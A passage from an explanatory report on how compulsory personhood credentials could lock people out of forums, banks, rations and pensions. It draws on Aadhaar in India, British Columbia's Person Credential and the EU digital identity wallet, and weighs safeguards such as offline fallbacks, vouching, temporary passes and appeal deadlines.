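The formula multiplies the shares as if the barriers were unrelated, but the same people often face several. In low- and middle-income countries, 75% of adults with no more than a primary education own a phone, compared with 93% of those with more schooling. People without ID also find it harder to buy a SIM card.

Overlap between these barriers lowers the total slightly. If every Indian who couldn't obtain a credential or pass the check also had no smartphone, the middle estimate would fall from 46% to 43%. Overlap has a larger effect on how hard people are to help. A homeless man with neither papers nor a phone needs both before he can use a credential, so a programme that removes one barrier will first help people who faced only that one.

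The formula also doesn't count people whom the issuer wrongly flags as duplicates. On the earlier estimates, this could happen to about 1% of newcomers to a database the size of Aadhaar's, and to 5% if one issuer enrolled the whole world. Most should get a credential if someone reviews their cases promptly. Without any review, the 5% rate would add about three percentage points to the middle estimate for the world.

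The formula also leaves out people who lose a phone, because it describes a single moment. Suppose a tenth of holders lose their credential each year and recovery takes six weeks. About 1.2% of holders would be locked out on any given day, but 10% would be locked out at some point during the year. Adler and colleagues say that nobody should permanently lose vital services by misplacing a phone, and that the fear of losing access can be a burden even when a recovery process exists.

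Others could get a credential but will refuse, some because they distrust the issuer and some because they have reasons to avoid carrying a phone at all. In South Asia, 37% of adults without a phone gave personal safety or security as a reason, which can include fear of theft or of threatening calls. No survey shows how many people would turn down a compulsory credential, and the number would depend heavily on what they stood to lose.

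Finally, people who have a credential may be unable to use it. In Vietnam, 70% of people own a digital ID but fewer than 20% have used it, according to Eichholtzer. This is weak evidence of exclusion, because many owners may have had no reason to use theirs. Adler and colleagues expect frequent checks to frustrate people who are less comfortable with technology, including older adults, whom AI-powered scams often target.

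### Who is most exposed

National averages hide how differently people get locked out.

- Manual workers with worn fingertips could fail a fingerprint check each time the credential comes up for renewal.
- Older people may be unable to make the journey to restore a blocked credential. Larkin and DiResta report that Nigeria's ID system cut some older people off from their SIM cards, and that the centres where they could regain access were sometimes far from home.
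- Disabled people may be unable to follow a liveness check, like Ghisi Devi, the pensioner who was too hard of hearing to blink on instruction.
- Children whose births nobody registered have no document for an issuer to check.
- Stateless people and refugees may hold papers that stop being valid when they cross a border or their legal status changes. A credential based on those papers could lapse with them.
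- People who share a phone depend on its owner, who can refuse to unlock it or use their credential without asking.
- Dissidents can lose access because a government wants them to. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile state could keep an issuer's hardware out of the country or deny credentials to particular groups.

The smartphone figures capture only some of the people who could be locked out. A dissident may already have a good phone, and a better phone would not help a child without a birth certificate. For people like these, c is the input that matters, even though it adds little to the national total.

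### A forum, a bank account and a food ration

A lockout rate measures how many people a service would refuse, but not how much they would lose. It also covers the whole population, and the rate among a particular service's users may be different.

Forum users are already online, so they are more likely to have a suitable device. About 70% of Indians aged 15 and over had used the internet in the three months before the government survey, and 57% owned a smartphone, so at least 18% of internet users had no smartphone of their own. If a forum required one, many of these people would lose their accounts, but most could read or post somewhere else.

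The numbers are worse for bank accounts. The World Bank found that 90% of Indian adults had an account and 65% had a phone of any kind, so at least 25% of adults, more than a quarter of account holders, had an account but no phone. A bank that required a phone-based credential for every transaction would cut these people off from their savings and wages, and switching banks would not help if the others had the same rule.

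A ration card covers a household, so one relative with a credential might be enough. But 14.5% of Indian households have no smartphone. If ration households were typical, about 116 million of the 800 million ration beneficiaries would live in homes without one. The true number is probably higher, because ration households are poorer than average. Pensions are a harder case, because pensioners usually have to prove that they are alive, which a relative's credential cannot do.

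The average ration discount in the Jharkhand study was worth Rs 595 a month. If a forum account is worth Rs 20 a month to each user, locking out 18% of users would cost an average of Rs 3.60 a month per user. A ration check would cause the same average loss per household by wrongly refusing only 0.6% of households. This comparison understates the difference in harm, since Rs 595 matters more to a poor family than to most forum users.

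A lockout rate that is acceptable for a forum could therefore be disastrous if people need the credential to get food. Even the most optimistic scenario doesn't come close to 0.6%.

### What would happen without personhood credentials?

Adler and colleagues argue that doing nothing could also exclude people. Websites that can't tell honest strangers from AI-run accounts may close to anonymous users or demand full identification. The researchers cite a proposal by two Chinese government agencies for a national system to link online activity to legal identities. They add that people may come to mistrust all strangers online, which could hurt some groups more than others.

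Full identification has most of the same barriers. People still need a document and, for online checks, usually a phone to photograph it. They also have to give their name, which will deter a dissident or a woman hiding from a violent husband. A personhood credential that accepted the same documents, as well as several other proofs, should therefore lock out no more people than full identification, and probably fewer.

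But a service that would otherwise have stayed open to everyone is a different comparison. Suppose the chance that a service will demand full identification is p, and that otherwise it stays open. If full identification would lock out a share I of people and a compulsory credential a share L, the credential excludes fewer people on average only when

L < pI, or p > L / I.

In the middle case for India, a compulsory credential locks out 46% of people (L). Suppose nobody refuses the anonymous credential, but a fifth of the people who could pass an identity check refuse to give their names. Full identification then locks out about 57% (I). On these numbers, a compulsory credential reduces exclusion only at services that were already more than 81% likely to demand full identification (p).

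The formula leaves out the harm bots do to a service that doesn't require the credential. If fake accounts fill a survey panel or buy up all the concert tickets, honest people lose out even though no one turned them away. That loss could justify locking some people out of a ticket shop, where bots may take most of the tickets. It is much less likely to justify locking people out of food rations, since they may have nowhere else to go.

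The threat that services will demand full identification is a stronger argument for offering credentials than for requiring them. A bank that now requires a passport to answer a general question could accept an anonymous credential instead without making anyone worse off. But if a forum that now admits anyone made the same credential compulsory, it would shut out people who don't have one.

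## Which safeguards would keep people from being locked out?

People in India already have a legal right to use something other than Aadhaar, which is the most obvious safeguard. Ration shops, banks and hospitals have refused people anyway, so a legal right alone is clearly not enough.

### The right to an alternative

Section 4(6) of the Aadhaar Act, in its present form since July 2019, requires any organisation that checks people's Aadhaar to tell them about "alternate and viable means of identification". The organisation must not deny them a service because they refuse or are unable to authenticate. But authentication is still compulsory wherever an Act of Parliament requires it, according to the text on Indian Kanoon, a legal database.

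An appendix to the state auditor's report, CAG (2021), quotes a separate clause that requires an alternative when authentication fails because of illness, injury, old age or a technical fault. A pensioner whose fingerprint fails therefore has a strong claim to another check, but one who refuses to give a fingerprint may not. When the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology restated the rule to parliament in August 2025, it left out the exception.

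The government has had to repeat the rule many times. Circulars in late 2017 told departments to accept other identification and record each case in an "exception register" for senior officials to audit, according to Business Standard. UIDAI wrote to them again in 2018, after reports of refusals. It repeated the instruction in 2021, when people complained that hospitals and vaccination centres had turned them away, as Biometric Update reported. The Ministry of Electronics & IT gave parliament the same assurance in March 2026.

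Surveys also suggest poor compliance. Muralidharan and colleagues note that in the 2019 national survey, 3.3% of people had been unable to open a bank account because of an Aadhaar problem and 0.8% had been unable to get a SIM card. Both kinds of refusal were illegal after the 2018 Supreme Court judgment. In an earlier survey in Rajasthan, 70% of those who were refused rations after a failed authentication had to come back the next day for another fingerprint scan instead of being offered an alternative.

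Krishna district in Andhra Pradesh did better. The state let village revenue officers approve a transaction when the technology failed. About 2% of beneficiaries still reported being denied rations, but the researchers found that officials resolved these cases quickly. Krishna is the richest district in the state, so poorer districts may not have managed as well.

Who controls the alternative matters a great deal. Kotwal and Ramaswami (2018), in *Aadhaar that doesn’t exclude*, note that monthly fingerprint checks put the ration dealer in charge, although the system was meant to protect people from dealers who cheat. Complaints may not reach anyone independent either. Scroll.in's *People cannot be denied essential services if they do not have Aadhaar* reports that UIDAI told people to complain to senior officials in the department that had refused them.

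Kotwal and Ramaswami prefer a scheme that Madhya Pradesh designed but abandoned just before launch. Agencies unconnected to the ration shops would have checked each household's biometrics once a year and issued barcoded coupons to spend at the shops. The state would have paid commissions by volume, giving administrators a reason to include people. The commissions might also have given them a reason to accept fakes, as payment per enrolment did for Aadhaar's operators.

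### Five suggestions from a decade of research

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar draw five suggestions from their work on biometric checks in Indian welfare:

1. **Provide a fallback that works offline.** People who always use the same ration shop might need an online check only once a year. Before deleting a ration card, officials should visit the household and confirm that nobody has used the card for 12 months in a row.
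2. **Put the beneficiary's experience ahead of budget savings.** For example, authentication can let people collect rations from any shop in the country, or choose cash instead of grain.
3. **Measure problems as they happen.** A call centre could make thousands of short calls a day to ask people whether they received their benefits.
4. **Ask about Aadhaar in national household surveys.** This would show how many people lose a service and who they are.
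5. **Build trust between the government and its critics.** Officials should admit that some savings come from excluding people, and critics should accept that reducing corruption matters.

The evidence is strongest for the first and third safeguards. Andhra Pradesh took fingerprints on paper or had trusted local officials verify payments, and the researchers found no evidence of exclusion there. They also tested phone monitoring in neighbouring Telangana and found that it significantly improved delivery of a public programme. The second safeguard fits the contrast between Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand, but those programmes differed in many ways. The last two are sensible, but neither has had a comparable test.

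An issuer of personhood credentials could not copy the call centre directly. It would have nobody to call if it kept no contact details, and its records would never include people who had failed to enrol. It would have to survey the general population, and do some of this in person because many of the people at risk have no phone.

### Why an easy fallback also helps impostors

In Andhra Pradesh, a village officer who approved a payment by hand could often recognise the person asking for it, but an online issuer usually can't. A fallback that is easy for a labourer with worn fingertips to use may therefore be just as easy for someone creating fake identities.

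Suppose H honest people need the fallback and F false applications arrive. If the check accepts a share a of the honest applicants and a share e of the false ones, the share of fakes among those admitted is

eF / (aH + eF).

The table assumes a million honest people and 500,000 false applications. The acceptance rates are invented.

| Check | Accepts (honest / false) | Honest people refused | Fakes admitted | Fakes among those admitted |
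|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 99% / 50% | 10,000 | 250,000 | 20% |
| Moderate | 90% / 10% | 100,000 | 50,000 | 5% |
| Strict | 60% / 1% | 400,000 | 5,000 | 0.8% |

Moving from the lenient check to the moderate one keeps out 200,000 more fakes and shuts out 90,000 more honest people. Moving from the moderate check to the strict one keeps out only 45,000 more fakes and shuts out 300,000 more honest people. The strict check is therefore better than the moderate one only if admitting one fake does more than about seven times as much harm as refusing one honest person. That might be true when the check controls access to an online vote, but it is very unlikely when it controls access to food.

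The number of false applications also matters. If AI agents can apply remotely at almost no cost, 500,000 false applications could become 10 million. The moderate check would then admit a million fakes, more than the 900,000 honest people it accepts, and even the strict check would admit 100,000 fakes.

Retries make this worse, because a fake with a 10% chance of passing each time has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries. An issuer can't simply ban retries, because honest people need them too. Making applications harder to mass-produce may work better than continuing to make the check stricter.

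### In-person review, vouching and temporary passes

In-person review does this best, because a person has to appear for every application. If each of the 1.5 million applications in the example took 15 minutes, about 210 full-time reviewers could handle them in a year. Travel is a bigger problem than staffing, since the people who need help may live far from an office or be unable to leave home. Staff would have to visit some of them. Video interviews are cheaper, but they make deepfakes possible again.

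Vouching suits people who have neighbours but no identity papers. An issuer can limit the harm from false vouching by capping how many newcomers each member may vouch for. If 10 million members could each vouch for one person a year and 1% sold their vouch, the issuer would admit up to 100,000 fake members a year. Adler and colleagues suggest adding a simple biometric check, such as a private profile picture that only a few trusted contacts can see but that the system can compare with other members' pictures. Vouching is least useful to people with few connections. Aadhaar had introducers who could vouch for people without documents, but they still failed to reach many homeless people.

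A third option is to admit people quickly but limit what they can do until a fuller review. Suppose the lenient check gives each successful applicant a temporary pass with a tenth of the normal allowance. The 250,000 fakes it admits could then do only as much as 25,000 fakes with full credentials, half as many as the moderate check admits. The lenient check would also turn away 10,000 honest people instead of 100,000.

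This works well for posting on a forum, but a vote can't be divided into tenths, and nobody can live on a tenth of a food ration. A ration office could instead provide a full month's grain and complete its review before the next month. Similarly, Aadhaar's enrolment slip lets people claim subsidies while they wait for a number. The issuer would still need at least a rough check for duplicates to stop people from collecting one temporary pass after another.

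### Several issuers without unlimited accounts

Someone who fails one issuer's check may pass another's. If each issuer can enrol 80% of people and failures at different issuers are unrelated, two issuers will reach 96% of people and three will reach 99.2%. In practice, the failures overlap. If 10% of people have neither papers nor a phone, and every issuer requires one or the other, adding issuers will never raise coverage above 90%. Adler and colleagues therefore advise services to find out which of their users lack the main credential and also accept a credential those users are likely to have.

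However, one person can get a credential from each independent issuer, so an operator who recruits 10,000 people could get up to 30,000 credentials from three issuers. Services and issuers can reduce this problem, but every method has a drawback.

| Remedy | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Split the allowance | A forum that wants at most nine posts per person allows three on each of three credentials | Someone with only one credential gets three posts |
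| Separate eligibility | Each issuer accepts only residents of its own state | The forum may learn where the user lives |
| Shared duplicate check | Issuers that rely on the same ID card check whether it has already been used with another issuer | Issuers exchange information about applicants |

Splitting the allowance protects privacy best, but it penalises people with the fewest documents. The shared check treats them more fairly, though some people will have chosen one issuer specifically to avoid dealing with another. The check also misses anyone who gives each issuer a different kind of proof, and catching them would require something close to a single central database.

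For most websites, allowing a few extra accounts per person is probably better than using a central database. A service that must enforce exactly one vote per person has a stronger case for using one.

### Recovery when the issuer knows its users

British Columbia's Person Credential shows that recovery is easier when the issuer knows who its users are. The Canadian province creates the credential from its ordinary identity card, the BC Services Card. According to the provincial government's *Get your Person credential*, each person may have only one, and must be at least 19 and own a smartphone or tablet. *Manage your Person credential*, also from the province, explains that holders can revoke the credential after losing a phone, and that the province automatically sends a new one when they update their card.

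Some services may still accept a revoked credential, much as an office might accept an expired driving licence. This is convenient when someone only needs to show their name, but in a personhood system it could leave one person with two working credentials.

The Person Credential contains details such as the holder's name and address, so it isn't anonymous. But holders can choose which facts to share, and the province says it doesn't see where they use the credential outside government services. This compromise is reasonable for official business but would serve a dissident poorly.

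The credential was still at an early stage in late 2026. The Government of British Columbia's *BC Wallet* says the province is moving the wallet into its Services Card app. *Digital Services Card*, a help page on a provincial test site, describes what appears to be the successor. It is optional, only selected pilot projects accept it, and most services offer another route, such as by post or in person. DIACC, a Canadian digital identity council, counts about 2.5 million people in the wider Services Card scheme and says they can't use the credential for non-government services.

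The main use British Columbia listed for its scheme in 2024 was letting lawyers read court records online. The provincial government says lawyers whose names differ between their two digital credentials can email an office to ask for a review. This is a sensible fallback, but lawyers are among the people best able to use one, so the scheme offers little evidence of how people without papers or a phone would fare under a compulsory credential.

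People can also lose a credential when its issuer closes. Australia Post shut its Digital iD app on 1 May 2026, and users lost access to the IDs stored in it, according to Australia Post's *Digital iD™ app is closed*. Before closing, a personhood issuer should have to give its users long notice and help them move to another issuer. Services would also have to let users link their old pseudonyms to their new ones, or those who switched issuers would lose their accounts even though they still had proof of personhood.

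### Appeals with a deadline

UIDAI sets deadlines for reactivating the Aadhaar number of someone wrongly recorded as dead. For other authentication problems, the Ministry of Electronics & IT promises "time-bound" help but does not specify a deadline.

A deadline for deciding appeals is much more useful if missing it has a consequence. The rules could require an issuer to restore access temporarily if it hasn't decided an appeal within, say, seven days. For food or a pension, temporary access should start as soon as the person appeals, because seven days is too long to wait.

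Anonymity does not have to prevent appeals. A woman who still has her phone can prove that she holds the cancelled credential without giving her name. If she has lost the phone, she has to go through recovery first, so the appeal and recovery processes need to work together.

### Failure rates for each group

UIDAI publishes no failure rates by age or occupation, and an issuer that protects privacy couldn't collect them from everyday use. The issuer could still test volunteers from each group before launch and publish the results.

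The tests would have to be fairly large. Rajasthan tried its pension app on only 15 to 20 people. If 5% of pensioners can't use an app, a test of 20 people has a 36% chance of finding no failures. To measure a 5% failure rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, an issuer needs about 1,800 people in each group. It should also count people who never get through, not just failed scans.

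### Gradual introduction and a rule for stopping

Andhra Pradesh phased in its smartcards and kept them optional, which probably helped it avoid the exclusion that followed Jharkhand's rapid rollout.

India's cooking gas subsidy shows that a government can suspend an ID-linked payment scheme and try again. Muralidharan and colleagues report that the government began paying the subsidy through Aadhaar-linked bank accounts in 2013, suspended the scheme because too few people had linked their numbers, and relaunched it in 2014 with another way to get paid. But black-market fuel prices fell by 13–19% after the suspension, which suggests that people were again diverting subsidised gas.

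Governments shouldn't rely on complaints to decide when to halt a scheme. Andhra Pradesh nearly scrapped its successful smartcards because local officials who could no longer skim as much money kept reporting problems. In Jharkhand, people really were being excluded, but many officials dismissed the complaints because they came from activists who opposed Aadhaar.

A better rule would set a limit in advance, such as pausing if the check causes more than one eligible person in 200 to lose the service in a month. Detecting an effect that small takes a lot of data. The Jharkhand experiment surveyed 3,840 households and could only just detect an increase of 2.4 percentage points. Detecting an increase of half a point, or one in 200, equally well would take about 88,000 households, roughly 23 times as many. A call centre that completed 5,000 interviews a day could reach that number in 18 days,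 although field staff would still need to find people without phones in person.

Phase-in rules can also reduce choice. Australian law keeps private providers out of the government's digital ID system until December 2026. Mobile ID World's *Australia Post Is Shutting Down Its Digital iD App* says this limited the app's commercial prospects and that the remaining alternatives are almost all government-issued.

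### Limits on who may demand a credential

The clearest legal safeguard is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024), which makes using the new digital identity wallet voluntary and forbids services to shut out or disadvantage people who don't use it. Without the ban on disadvantage, a website could admit people without a wallet but hide their posts or make them wait for weeks. Organisations that want to rely on the wallet must also register in their member state, according to EUR-Lex, so regulators will at least know who is asking for it.

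These rules have barely been tested in practice. Member states have until 24 December 2026 to offer a wallet, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three had done so. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported on 2 December that a Latvian official said practically no country would meet the deadline. Digital rights groups have warned that the privacy safeguards aren't ready, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

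Alternatives to the wallet will be most at risk if nearly everyone has one, because a bank could then save money by closing the counter that serves the few who don't. India's government began loosening the Supreme Court's limits on private use of Aadhaar within six months of the ruling. A law on personhood credentials would be harder to weaken if it required services to keep an alternative open, made them report how many people used it, and let an independent regulator fine services that turned people away.
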